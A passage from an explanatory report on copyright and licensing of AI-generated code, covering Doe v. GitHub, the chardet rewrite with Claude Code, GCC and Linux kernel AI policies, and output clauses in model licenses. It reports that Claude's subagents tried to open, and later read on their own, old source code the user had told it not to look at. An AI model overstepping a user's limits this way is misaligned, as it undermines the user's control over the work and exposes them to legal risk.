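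Part of the request would be hard for even a willing developer to meet, because the training inputs include other people's books. Giving copies to every user would infringe those authors' copyrights unless the developer had their permission or another defense. The Foundation can grant permission only for its own book.

The quoted request covers everything needed to study and rebuild a model, but not the license of the model's output. Skoll's original notice therefore went further. A developer could do everything the Foundation asked and still let users publish the model's output under any license, as GCC's users do with the programs they compile.

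## Generated code that repeats its sources: Copilot and chardet

A developer who publishes code written by a language model may be publishing part of somebody else's program. The copied code can come from the model's training data, in which case the user may never have heard of the program, or from files that the user provided or the model opened while working. Under the GPL's output rule, only the content of the output matters, not how the code got there. But the code's origin affects what people can prove and whether the user could have known which license applied.

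### Doe v. GitHub

Microsoft owns GitHub, the world's largest host of open-source code. Its assistant Copilot uses a language model to write code from a programmer's prompts. GitHub and OpenAI trained the model on billions of lines of public code. Much of that code came with conditions, which often require anyone who copies it to keep the author's name and the copyright notice.

Two anonymous developers sued in November 2022, and others later joined them (Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Morgan, 2024, *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI*). They alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduces code from its training data and leaves out the notices. Their main claim relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American statute. That section prohibits intentionally removing or altering copyright management information, such as an author's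 name, a copyright notice or license terms.

#### How the case shrank

In May 2023 Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the other claims. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* lists fraud and interference with contracts among the dismissed claims. According to Skadden (2023), the privacy claims failed because the plaintiffs had not shown how any misuse of their personal data had injured them. Tigar also required the plaintiffs to show an injury to their own property, and a match between Copilot's output and some other GitHub user's code was not enough.

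The plaintiffs then added examples of their own code, but Tigar dismissed the DMCA claim again in June 2024. He read section 1202(b) as covering only identical copies and found that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged any, according to *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2024). *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed* (Law360, 2024) reports that this dismissal was final and that he also rejected the requests for punitive damages and unjust enrichment. The claims for breach of contract survived.

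An identicality requirement would make section 1202(b) nearly useless against a language model, which can reproduce a long function and change one variable name. Other courts had not settled the point, and in September 2024 Tigar let the plaintiffs appeal it before the rest of the case went ahead (discussed in Sinatra, 2024, *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*). The Authors Guild and publishers' associations filed briefs supporting the plaintiffs, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported the defendants (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Doe 1 v. Github*).

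#### The appeal

The appeals court ruled on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, Judge Miller (2026) first held that the plaintiffs had standing to sue. They had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury, because their complaint included examples in which Copilot had produced "essentially verbatim" copies of their code.

The plaintiffs lost anyway, for a reason that had little to do with identicality. The court agreed with OpenAI's argument in *Brief of OpenAI Appellees* (Gratz, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) that the statute requires somebody to remove information from an existing work. On the plaintiffs' own account, Copilot removes nothing, because it writes new works "that never contained that information".

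The court in effect treated Copilot like someone who writes out a page from memory without adding the author's name, rather than someone who photocopies the page and cuts the name off. Both people may have infringed copyright, but only the second has removed copyright management information.

The ruling leaves some room for other plaintiffs. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported the defendants, acknowledges in its *Doe v. Github* (2026) that close similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the court declined to consider the plaintiffs' "input" theory, which concerned the code that went into the models, because they had not properly raised it earlier. A plaintiff who raises this theory in time, with evidence that a company stripped notices from code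 before training, would have a better chance.

In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (2026), the EFF's Mullin called the decision a big win for programmers. Anthropic cited the decision the next day against music publishers suing over song lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

Only two contract claims remain in the developers' case. By the time of the appeal, the complaint contained no ordinary claim for copyright infringement, so the appeals court had no reason to decide whether Copilot's output infringes anyone's copyright or whether training was fair use.

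#### What the ruling means for someone who uses Copilot

Suppose Copilot suggests a forty-line function that closely matches one in a GPL-covered program, and a company puts it in a proprietary app. If the function is original enough for copyright to protect, the program's developers can still sue the company for infringement. The decision in *Doe v. GitHub* would help the company only against an additional claim about the missing notice.

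The company is also worse off than an early Bison user, whose generated file at least contained a copyright notice. A Copilot user may have no sign that the forty lines were copied. How often Copilot reproduces existing code is disputed. GitHub argued that the plaintiffs had failed to find matching suggestions in ordinary use of Copilot.

### How chardet lost its copyleft license

chardet is a Python library that guesses a text's encoding, the scheme that maps stored bytes to characters. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by converting code from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, into Python. It therefore inherited Mozilla's license, the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL). The LGPL is a weaker form of copyleft that lets proprietary programs use a library but requires modified versions of the library itself to stay under the LGPL.

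Changing such a license usually requires every contributor's consent, as Tran (2026) points out in *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite*. Their consent would have been difficult to get for chardet, because Pilgrim deleted his online accounts in 2011 and the project's README names five people who continued it after that.

One of them, Dan Blanchard, has maintained chardet since 2012. He wanted to get it into Python's standard library, but the LGPL had ruled that out in 2015. The old design had also become slow. In early 2026 he spent five days rewriting chardet with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can open files and run commands as well as write code. He released the rewrite as version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT license and reported that it was 41 times faster.

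Pilgrim reappeared on GitHub to object. In *Original chardet author disputes maintainers' relicensing claim as LGPL violation*, robin_reala quotes him as writing that the maintainers "have no such right" and that modified code must keep its license. By 5 March, LWN had covered the dispute in *The relicensing of chardet* (2026).

#### What Claude had seen

Blanchard later published the transcripts of his sessions. He had started with an empty repository and a list of requirements, including keeping chardet's public interface the same and basing nothing on GPL or LGPL code. He told Claude not to look at the old source. On the first day, one of Claude's subagents (a helper process that takes on part of a task) tried to open his copy of the old source, and he refused permission.

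Claude still read some old code during the rewrite:

- Blanchard asked it to use three files that classify encodings, match them to languages and prepare training data. He had written almost everything in them.
- While writing a speed comparison, it looked up function names and parameters in two earlier versions.
- Its subagents decided on their own to read `universaldetector.py`, a 567-line file from version 6.0.0, to check how some old options behaved. Blanchard had committed the new detection engine two days earlier.

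He called the last of these the biggest exposure. In his defense, he noted that Git, which tracks changes to the code, attributes 510 of the 567 lines to him and 32 to Pilgrim. This is weaker evidence of authorship than it looks, because Git credits each line to the last person who changed it. Blanchard himself says the file contains architectural patterns from Mozilla's code. The timing is a better defense, because the engine was already finished and the file could not have shaped it.

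However, it could have shaped the engine through Claude's training data, which included chardet. When Blanchard asked for a description from memory, Claude explained much of the old architecture correctly but left out several components and invented names for things that have none in the code. The test suggests that Claude had retained more of the design than of the text. But asking for a description is a much less sensitive test of memorization than the extraction experiments on books, so it can't rule out that Claude had memorized some passages.

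#### How similar the versions are

Blanchard compared the versions with two plagiarism detectors. JPlag breaks code into small units and ignores formatting and variable names, so it can detect copied code even if someone has renamed the variables. Copydetect looks for matching fingerprints in individual files.

| Versions compared | JPlag average | JPlag maximum | Copydetect average | Copydetect maximum |
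|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% | 93.75% | 100% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% | 67.35% | 100% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% | 3.30% | 59.21% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% | 0% | 0% |

JPlag's average scores are a poor measure of copying. Version 6.0.0 scored only 3.3 percent against its predecessor, even though its detection code was unchanged, because Blanchard had added so much other code. The maximum score is more informative, and it is very low for version 7.0.0, where JPlag found three matches: some import statements, the setup of a command-line tool, and two unrelated lists of short values. Copydetect's 59 percent comes from a three-line file that starts the program and would look much the same in any Python package.

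Git also attributes no lines of 7.0.0 to Pilgrim, compared with 1,207 in 6.0.0. That adds little, since Git would attribute none to him even if someone had retyped his code word for word.

Blanchard was measuring his own work, but the versions are public and anyone can repeat the comparison. The figures are good evidence that 7.0.0 does not copy the old text. They are weaker evidence about whether it copies the old program's structure, which copyright can also protect.

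### Clean rooms and substantial similarity

Copyright owners rarely have direct proof of copying, so they usually have to show that the defendant had access to their work and that the two works are substantially similar in the elements copyright protects.

Clean-room rewriting is a way to disprove access. One team reads the old program and writes a specification of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the code, writes a new program from the specification. Any resemblance must then come from the specification or from the problem itself. Compaq used this method in 1982 to reproduce the built-in software of IBM's personal computer.

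Blanchard had tried to divide the work in the same way, writing the specification himself and having Claude write the code. But both had already been exposed to the old code, and he admits that the process only approximated a clean room. Critics concluded that the new version must be tainted.

The law doesn't require a clean room, and a programmer who has read a program may still write a different one that does the same job. Blanchard cites *Sony v. Connectix*, in which Connectix copied Sony's code while developing its product and won on fair use because the finished product contained none of it. Without a clean room, Blanchard can't argue that nobody involved had access to the old code, so his case depends on how similar the new code is to the old.

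American courts often assess similarity between programs with a three-step test from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). Blanchard applied this test to chardet himself.

1. Abstraction. The court describes the program at several levels, from its general purpose down to individual lines. Every version of chardet has the same purpose. One level down, the old versions ran dozens of detectors called probers in parallel, each of which kept its own confidence score. Version 7.0.0 instead passes the text through twelve stages in sequence, and each stage either gives an answer or narrows the list of candidates. Below that are the scoring formulas, the data tables and the code.
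2. Filtration. The court sets aside everything copyright doesn't protect. For chardet this includes the idea of scoring encodings by how often certain bytes occur together, which detectors from Google, IBM and Firefox also use. It includes facts, such as which plain character can replace a curly quotation mark. The names of chardet's public functions are less certain. When Google copied 11,500 lines of such declarations from Java, the Supreme Court excused it as fair use.
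3. Comparison. The court compares what is left. The architecture and the scoring are different, and the matching code is mostly boilerplate.

Blanchard's filtration is a little too generous in places. He treats a table of equivalent encoding names as pure fact, but one entry replaces ASCII with Windows-1252, which is partly a decision about what users need. His grouping of encodings by era is also a judgment, but he can reuse it because he wrote it and may license it again on any terms. Neither the table nor the grouping is likely to make the whole library a derivative work.

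On this evidence, 7.0.0 is probably not a derivative of the old chardet, and the LGPL doesn't apply to it. Fontana, the critic of the Remind notice and a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, leaned the same way. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he saw no basis so far for requiring the LGPL, because nobody had identified protected material that survived from earlier versions or offered another workable theory. Pilgrim was right that a modified version must stay under the LGPL, but that doesn't settle whether 7.0.0 is a modified version. The shared name and version numbering suggest that it is, but copyright doesn't protect the name. Some critics said that a new name would have avoided the quarrel.

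#### The objection that remains

Many people thought the rewrite was wrong even if it was lawful. An OSnews article called it "license-washing", while conceding that the law was unsettled. The worry is the same as Skoll's about "copyleft washing".

Companies could always escape a copyleft license by rewriting the program, but they had to pay programmers for months of work. Blanchard accepts that with AI, one person can afford such a rewrite, and that this weakens copyleft as a means of enforcement. If a model can write a substitute for most programs within days, companies can avoid the GPL as easily as they once avoided Bison's old terms.

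No court has ruled on a rewrite of this kind. Chardet did not return to the LGPL after Pilgrim objected. Blanchard kept publishing new versions, and the release notes in chardet's documentation credit changes to "Dan Blanchard via Claude". He later replaced the MIT license with 0BSD, which sets no conditions, so that it would matter less whether anyone can own code a model has written.

### Where a model works like a compiler

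A compiler's output keeps the copyright status of the code it translates. What follows tries to extend this reasoning from the GNU Project to a model that receives somebody's code as input, a comparison the Project has not made in its answers about output.

The comparison works well for translation. A developer might give a model a GPL-covered C library and ask for a function-by-function translation into Rust. The Rust version keeps the original's organization and the detailed steps of each function, so it is a derivative work, and the developer can distribute it only under the GPL. This holds even though the two versions will have no lines in common and a plagiarism detector might find nothing.

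If a model fixes a bug in a GPL-covered program, the fixed program still consists almost entirely of the old code, so anyone who distributes it must use the GPL. The Software Freedom Conservancy takes this view in its June 2026 *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*, which says that most sessions begin with a codebase and not just a prompt, and that changes to a copylefted codebase "must be licensed under the project's license". However, the developer could also use a new function elsewhere under other terms if the function borrows nothing from the project.

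The comparison with a compiler doesn't hold for a rewrite, because a compiler has to work from the programmer's expression, while a model can discard that expression and keep only the program's behavior. The rights in the input then carry over only as far as the output still contains protected parts of it, and the only way to find out is to compare the two. It doesn't matter what the user called the task, so a developer who asks for a fresh rewrite and gets a lightly reworded copy has a derivative work.

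A commenter on the OSnews article asked whether someone could feed the Windows source code to a model and release the result as free software. If the model translated the source into Rust, Microsoft would have a strong case. If the model worked only from a description of how Windows behaves, the project would resemble Wine and ReactOS, which volunteers wrote to run Windows programs without copying its code.

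A model can also add code that was in neither the prompt nor the user's files. GCC adds routines from its runtime library to the programs it compiles, but its developers know which routines these are and have written an exception for them. A model might fix a bug in the Linux kernel with a routine it memorized from a program whose license is incompatible with the kernel's. The kernel's license would then cover the fix as part of the kernel, but the owner of the routine could still object.

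### Keeping records and choosing copyleft

The Conservancy doesn't claim to know how courts will treat code that comes from training data, and it intends its practical advice to be useful whatever they decide. It warns developers not to conclude too quickly that models are "copyright-washing-machines that ruin copyleft".

The Conservancy calls disclosure a moral imperative. It says contributors should state which AI system and version they used, and for what, in a form that software can read from the project's change history. They should also save their prompts and notes and archive them as if they were part of the Corresponding Source, the GPL's term for the material that people need to build and modify a program. The Conservancy recommends this practice but does not claim that the GPL already requires it.

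The chardet dispute is a good argument for keeping such records. Without the transcripts, nobody could have known that Claude read `universaldetector.py`, which hurt Blanchard on the question of access, or that the detection engine already existed by then, which helped him on timing. A developer who expects a lawsuit might therefore prefer not to keep records, but a project deciding whether to accept a contribution is better off with them.

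The Conservancy advises developers to "Copyleft Everything". It reasons that every widely used model was trained on a great deal of copylefted code, so releasing generated code under a permissive license is riskier than releasing it under a copyleft one. If a court found that a generated file contained code under GPL version 3, a project under the same license might only have to restore the missing notices. But a project under the MIT license would have to remove the code or put the combined program under the GPL, and companies might already have built proprietary products on that project.

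This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't cover every case, because the memorized code might be proprietary or its license might conflict with the project's. The Conservancy therefore recommends licenses that are compatible with many other copyleft licenses. It has also offered staff time to copyleft-next, a project to write a new copyleft license, so that developers might eventually have one designed with generated code in mind.

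## Why GCC declines most code written by language models

The Conservancy's recommendations are for projects that accept generated code. GCC turns most of it away.

In March 2026 a developer asked on GCC's mailing list whether the project had a policy on bug fixes from language models, and learned that the steering committee was still working on one. The Free Software Foundation already knew about the problem, since *Licensing Birds of a Feather* (Siewicz, 2025) had put generated contributions on the agenda for a session at the 2025 GNU Tools Cauldron, a meeting of developers who work on GCC and related tools. According to GCC (2026), the committee approved a working group on 24 April and wanted a first assessment within three months. GCC's *July 2026 Archives by date* (2026) lists David Edelsohn's announcement of the finished policy near the end of July. Edelsohn had also announced the GCC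 Runtime Library Exception in 2009.

### What GCC accepts

Under GCC's *AI Policy*, the project for now declines any "legally significant" contribution that includes a language model's output or derives from it. Maintainers may still accept legally insignificant contributions if the contributor clearly marks them, and they may accept generated test cases of any size. Commit messages for generated content must include an "Assisted-by:" tag, and a human who understands the change must submit it and answer questions about it. GCC will review the policy by the start of 2027.

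Contributors may use models for research, debugging, finding bugs and helping to review patches, as long as the output stays out of what they submit. For someone who wants to fix a crash in the compiler, the rules work like this:

| What the model did | What happens to the contribution |
|---|---|
| Explained the crash, after which the contributor wrote a thirty-line fix | The policy does not apply |
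| Wrote a three-line fix | Maintainers may accept it if the contributor marks it |
| Wrote a thirty-line fix | GCC declines it |
| Wrote a thirty-line fix, which the contributor then reworked | GCC declines it, because it derives from generated code |
| Wrote an eighty-line test that triggers the crash | Maintainers may accept it |

It's FOSS's *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly* reports that "legally significant" has the same meaning as in the GNU Project's instructions to maintainers. The GNU Project's *Legally Significant Changes* sets the threshold at around 15 lines of code or text. Above that, the Free Software Foundation needs copyright papers from the author for any package it owns. Repetitive changes, such as renaming a variable in two hundred places, don't count, and neither do ideas or bug reports. But small changes by the same person add up, so two ten-line fixes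 are together legally significant.

Counting lines by person is a sensible way to decide whose papers the Foundation needs, but it works less well for generated code. If ten people each submit ten lines from the same model, none of them reaches the limit, yet GCC has gained a hundred lines of doubtful ownership. The 15-line limit is also a publisher's guideline, like the GNU Project's judgment about gperf's seven lines, and no court has to follow either.

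Developers have given two reasons for the exception for tests. Myers (2026), in *Nominations for Anthropic's Claude for Open Source program*, quotes Siddhesh Poyarekar, who thought it was probably no big deal because the project had long copied tests from bug reports without much regard for who owned them. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026) says that a bad test is much easier to remove than bad code. Tests also don't end up in the programs that GCC compiles.

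The policy exempts code that GCC imports from other projects, such as libsanitizer, which comes from LLVM and detects memory errors. According to It's FOSS, LLVM lets contributors use any AI tool if they disclose its use and take responsibility for the result. So generated code that GCC would decline from its own contributors could still enter GCC through LLVM.

### Code that nobody owns and code that somebody else owns

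The policy doesn't give reasons, but a developer who helped write an early draft gave two on the mailing list in April. Copyright may not protect generated code, in which case the contributor has nothing to license. Or the model may have copied the code from another program, and then only that program's owner can license it.

A contributor who opposed a strict rule had used AI tools to develop many GCC fixes and said they had reviewed and tested every line. They had also signed off on each patch, certifying under the Developer Certificate of Origin that they had the right to submit the code under the project's license. In their view, this puts responsibility in the right place whether someone typed, pasted or generated the code. The drafter answered that people know what they have typed or pasted but can't know whether a model has copied something.

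The two also disagreed about how often models copy. The contributor cited a GitHub study of 453,780 Copilot suggestions, which found 41 verbatim reproductions of training data, or about 0.009 percent. This was roughly one for every ten weeks that a person used Copilot, and almost all were boilerplate found in many programs. The drafter put little weight on figures from a company that sells the tool, and pointed to research in which models had reproduced books. Another participant objected that those researchers had told the models to continue a text verbatim.

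A study cited by stefanha (2025) in *How to check copyright?* tested 14 models and found that between 0.88 and 2.01 percent of generated code was strikingly similar to existing code. This is at least about a hundred times GitHub's figure, but the study counted close similarity, which is a looser standard than the verbatim copying GitHub counted and is nearer to the one courts use.

Even at GitHub's rate, a project with a hundred regular Copilot users would get about ten copied passages a week, though copyright would protect few of them. The contributor expected that any code a model repeated while working on GCC would come mostly from GCC or other free compilers, whose licenses are usually compatible. That's plausible in general, but it doesn't help a maintainer decide about a particular patch.

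The drafter has the better argument. A sign-off identifies who is responsible for the code, but it isn't evidence of where the code came from. It also doesn't protect anyone who distributes the code. According to *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), a legal overview from the Free Software Foundation Europe, not knowing that a model copied something is no defense in most countries.

### How much a human has to contribute

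The drafter's other reason depends on the rule that a copyrighted work needs a human author. Stephen Thaler tried to register a US copyright for a picture and named his AI system as its sole author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal because the Copyright Act requires a human author. The court didn't decide how much a person using AI as a tool must contribute to count as the author.

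The Copyright Office addressed that question in a January 2025 report. As FSFE summarizes it, a prompt alone does not currently make the user the author of the output. The prompt conveys an idea, and the model determines how to express it and fills in whatever the user left out. The same prompt can also produce different outputs, which indicates that the user doesn't control the expression. Repeatedly revising the prompt doesn't change this, because effort isn't a basis for copyright. A sufficiently creative prompt can be copyrighted, but that copyright doesn't extend to the output.

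Developers can get more protection by contributing code of their own. If they ask a model to correct a function they wrote, they keep their rights in whatever part of it remains recognizable. They can also own their changes to generated code and the way they select and arrange it. The Copyright Office took this approach to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book that Kris Kashtanova made with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. It protected Kashtanova's text and the arrangement of text and pictures, but not the individual pictures.

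FSFE compares those pictures to a program's functions and modules. On that view, a developer who designed a program's structure and had a model write each function could object to someone copying the whole program, but perhaps not to someone copying a single function.

Carefully reviewing a model's output is probably not enough to make a contributor its author. The developers of the Glasgow Haskell Compiler (GHC), the main compiler for the Haskell language, argued about this in July 2026. A draft of their AI policy said a contributor who reviewed every line, revised it where necessary and took full responsibility had met the standard of human authorship. One participant objected that such a person is only a reviewer. Under American copyright law, the objection seems right for any line the contributor left unchanged.

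European courts have mostly reached similar results. According to FSFE, a Prague court held in 2023 that simply writing a prompt generally can't make someone an author. A Munich court denied copyright in three logos made with AI but accepted that successive prompts might sometimes shape an output enough to reflect the user's personality.

Some countries grant rights in computer-generated works. In the United Kingdom, the author of such a work is whoever made the arrangements needed to create it, though FSFE notes that British courts have not yet tested this rule on language models. Ireland has a similar provision. Ukraine has a separate right in generated works, which can belong to the makers of the AI program or to its lawful users. A GPL notice on a generated function might therefore be enforceable in the United Kingdom but not in the United States, where the function could have no owner.

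### Why this matters more for copyleft

As FSFE points out, nobody can attach copyleft terms to code that has no copyright.

Suppose a GPL-covered program has 10,000 lines, including a 2,000-line module for reading image files that a model wrote from a short prompt. A company that puts the whole program in a proprietary product infringes copyright because it has copied 8,000 lines that people wrote, but it probably wouldn't infringe if it took only the module. The more of its code the project generates this way, the more other people can take without following the GPL.

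The GNU Project has long treated ownership as the basis for enforcement. According to its *Copyright Papers*, the Free Software Foundation collects papers from contributors so that it can defend a package's GPL status in court. Owning the code also lets the Foundation grant exceptions, as it did for Bison. The GCC Runtime Library Exception depends on ownership too, because if the library routines had no copyright, a developer who used a proprietary optimizer would need no permission to use them.

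GHC has less to lose because it uses a permissive BSD license. One of its developers argued that losing copyright in parts of the compiler would change little, because people could already use the code almost as they liked. The developer saw this as a problem for projects that want to restrict some uses, such as GCC. Another participant feared that a significant amount of generated code could endanger the copyright in the whole project, and wanted GHC to consult lawyers. The decision on *Zarya of the Dawn* suggests that only the generated parts would lose protection.

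A permissive license doesn't remove the other risk, that a model has copied somebody else's code. The GHC developer who wasn't worried about losing copyright still listed copying among the questions for a lawyer.

For GCC, too, any single generated patch would weaken copyright protection only slightly. A file with thousands of human-written lines keeps its protection if someone adds thirty generated ones. Copied code is the more immediate danger, because one copyrighted passage can be enough for a lawsuit.

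### The Linux kernel's different choice

The Linux kernel is also under the GPL, but it accepts generated code. Its *AI Coding Assistants* document requires the human submitter to review the code, make sure it complies with the kernel's license, sign off and take full responsibility. AI agents must not sign off. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the document, which shipped with Linux 7.0, to a discussion among maintainers in late 2025.

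The two projects differ most over bugs. A GCC contributor may use a model to find a bug but may not use the model's code in a fix longer than about 15 lines. The kernel's instructions require an AI assistant that finds a bug to write and test a fix too, on the grounds that an assistant that can find a bug can almost always fix it. The assistant must also disclose what it could not build or test, because maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

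The policies may differ because the kernel's contributors keep their copyrights, so the project never depended on a single owner to enforce the GPL the way many GNU packages do. That would explain why its maintainers worry less about a few lines that copyright doesn't protect. Submitters would still need to know that a model hasn't copied its code, and the kernel's document doesn't cover how they can.

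GCC's rule is stricter than the law on authorship requires. It excludes code derived from a model's output even if a person has rewritten enough of it to own the result. The contributor who opposed a strict rule made a similar complaint. But under this rule, maintainers don't have to judge how much of every patch a human wrote.

The rule depends on contributors' honesty. The same contributor admitted to not mentioning AI tools in the past for fear that GCC would reject the patches. In an online discussion summarized in *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it*, a maintainer of manual pages said it was easy to recognize generated code from occasional contributors. A developer of systemd, which manages services on Linux, thought that a competent programmer's work with a recent model was indistinguishable from handwritten code. Both could be right, because maintainers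 wouldn't notice generated code that looks handwritten.

### How compiled code differs from prompted code

People who compile their own programs with GCC don't have this problem. In *Andrien*, an American case that FSFE describes, a man had a printer rescale and print a collection of maps. The court held that he was the sole author because the printer had mechanically carried out his directions without changing the substance of his expression. FSFE applies the case to AI tools that correct a person's own code, but it fits a compiler even better, since GCC translates what the programmer has already written.

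Suppose one programmer writes two hundred lines of C to sort a company's invoices and flag the late ones, and another asks a model for a program that does the same. The first programmer keeps the copyright in the code after GCC compiles it. The second supplied only an idea, and the model chose the structure and the individual steps. If the second programmer had written out each step in detail and the model had converted them one by one, the result would be closer to a compiled program, and the programmer could probably claim copyright in the parts that follow those steps.

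The exceptions for Bison and GCC assume that users have rights of their own in the output. Even if an AI company gave up all its claims to a model's output, a user who contributed only a prompt might have no copyright to license. A business in that position can at least keep its source code secret, but a free software project has to publish its code and can rely only on copyright to stop others from making it proprietary.

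## What model licenses say about training on outputs

In its terms of use, OpenAI gives users whatever rights it has in ChatGPT's answers but forbids them to use those answers to build competing models. Meta and Google also have output clauses, which are terms in a model's license or terms of service about what people may do with its outputs. These clauses restrict distillation, which is training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model.

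### Two ways to distill a model

Suppose two models have to continue the text "The capital of Australia is". For the next token, the teacher gives Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 8 percent and Melbourne 2 percent, while a half-trained student gives them 50, 40 and 10. One way to distill the teacher is to compare all of these numbers, using a formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

```
loss = sum over positions t, and over tokens v, of  T(v) × log( T(v) / S(v) )
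```

`T(v)` is the teacher's probability for token `v` at that position, and `S(v)` is the student's. The training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss. In the example, the loss is about 0.37, and it reaches zero only when the student's three percentages match the teacher's.

The other way uses only the text that the teacher wrote:

```
loss = sum over positions t of  −log S(y_t)
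```

Here `y_t` is the token the teacher wrote at position `t`. If it wrote "Canberra", the loss is 0.69, and the student's other percentages don't appear in the formula. A single answer therefore doesn't show the 8 percent for Sydney. But if the developer asked the same question many times and the software drew tokens at random, about one answer in twelve would be Sydney. Averaged over enough answers, the two losses differ only by a constant, so both methods move the student toward the same probabilities, though the first needs far fewer examples.

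The full probabilities take up much more space. A set of 100,000 answers with 500 tokens each is about 200 megabytes of text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the probabilities would be five trillion numbers, or about 10 terabytes. They are also harder to get, because a developer needs the teacher's weights or a service that returns every probability. Hosted models usually return the text and at most a few top probabilities. The second method needs only a file of questions and answers.

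van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, also distinguish off-policy from on-policy distillation. In the off-policy kind, the student trains on text prepared in advance, usually by the teacher. In the on-policy kind, the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities serve to grade it. Meta used both for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that it distilled from its larger Muse and released in August 2026, as Hugging Face (2026), a platform for sharing models, announced. According to Verdict, the first phase of training used the teacher's logits, the raw scores from which software calculates the probabilities. Meta had easy access to these because it owned the teacher.

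These methods don't copy the teacher's weights unless the student starts out as a copy of all or part of the teacher. Otherwise, the student has its own weights, often far fewer, and the teacher only supplies numbers or text to train on.

The student can still memorize text from the teacher's answers. If those answers included a file from the Linux kernel, that file could end up in the student's weights too, and the kernel's developers would have the same claim against the student as against any other model that contained it.

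### Llama: from a ban to a naming rule

Meta's *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, dated 18 July 2023, prohibits using the model "or any output or results" from it to improve any large language model except Llama 2 and its derivative works (Meta, 2023).

A developer might argue that training a new model from scratch doesn't "improve" anything. Meta's later licenses make this argument harder to maintain, because they refer to using outputs to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve" a model, as if the first three were forms of the fourth. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* describes the Llama 2 and Llama 3 ban more broadly than the license does, as covering any AI model, "LLM or otherwise". The wording of the license, which is what a company agrees to, would still allow it to train an image classifier on Llama 2's answers.

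With Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta dropped its ban on using Llama's outputs to train other models. But if someone distributes a model trained on those outputs or makes it available, its name must begin with "Llama". Meta kept this wording for Llama 3.2 in September 2024 and in its *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* of 2025. A marked-up comparison, *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), shows how the output ban and the naming rule changed.

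Each license still applies to the models that Meta released under it, so anyone using Llama 2 or the original Llama 3 is still subject to the ban. Muse Glimmer has neither a ban nor a naming rule, because Meta released it under the Apache License 2.0, which has no output clause.

### Gemma: the student as a derivative

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on 1 April 2026, allow distillation of its open-weight Gemma models but treat the resulting model as if it were a modified copy of Gemma. The terms define "Model Derivatives" as modifications of Gemma, works based on it, and any other model created by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights, operations or outputs "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma". The definition explicitly includes distillation that uses "intermediate data representations" and training on synthetic data that Gemma generated. The April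 2024 version of the terms had the same definition.

The outputs are not Model Derivatives, and Google "claims no rights" in them. Someone who asks Gemma for a thousand recipes can print them in a cookbook on any terms. But if they train a model on the recipes to make it perform like Gemma, Google's terms apply to that model.

Google's definition of "derivatives" doesn't depend on copyright law, although the word suggests copyright. The GPL covers a work only as far as the copyright owner's rights extend, whereas a Gemma derivative can be a model that contains none of Google's weights or text. Google's definition resembles the original Remind notice, which declared a model's output to be a derived product of the calendar program. But Google put its definition in an agreement that people accept by using Gemma, rather than presenting it as a statement of what copyright law already provides.

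The definition also covers only transfers meant to make the new model perform like Gemma. A company that has Gemma label a million emails and trains a spam filter on the labels has transferred something from Gemma's output, but arguably not for that purpose.

These terms do not cover Google's newest open-weight models. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the model's release under Apache 2.0, and the older terms refer Gemma 4 users to the new license. Google still uses the broad definition elsewhere, such as in its *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use*, which cover its open medical models.

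### DeepSeek and the permissive licenses

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 under the MIT license in January 2025. That license has no clause about outputs, so people may train other models on R1's answers. A model trained this way doesn't need to carry the MIT notice if it contains no part of R1.

DeepSeek also used R1 to train smaller student models from other companies' base models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that these students are subject to both the MIT license and the terms of their base models. It also says that DeepSeek applies its own agreement, with use restrictions, to its non-distilled models. That is true of several earlier models but not of R1.

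The base model's license matters because the student contains a modified copy of the base model's weights. For example, the license of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B's teacher allows any name, but Meta's license for the base model requires the student's name to begin with "Llama". DeepSeek's name for the student doesn't comply unless Meta agreed to an exception.

Output clauses are less common among open-weight models than the attention to Llama's and Gemma's licenses might suggest. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026 and found that 61.4 percent had permissive licenses, mainly Apache and MIT.

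### Terms for hosted models

OpenAI's terms of March 2023 forbade customers to use output to develop competing models (OpenAI 2023). Its *Terms of Use* (2026), in force for individuals since 1 January, contain the same ban and also forbid users to extract output automatically. They assign all of OpenAI's rights in the output, "if any", to the user.

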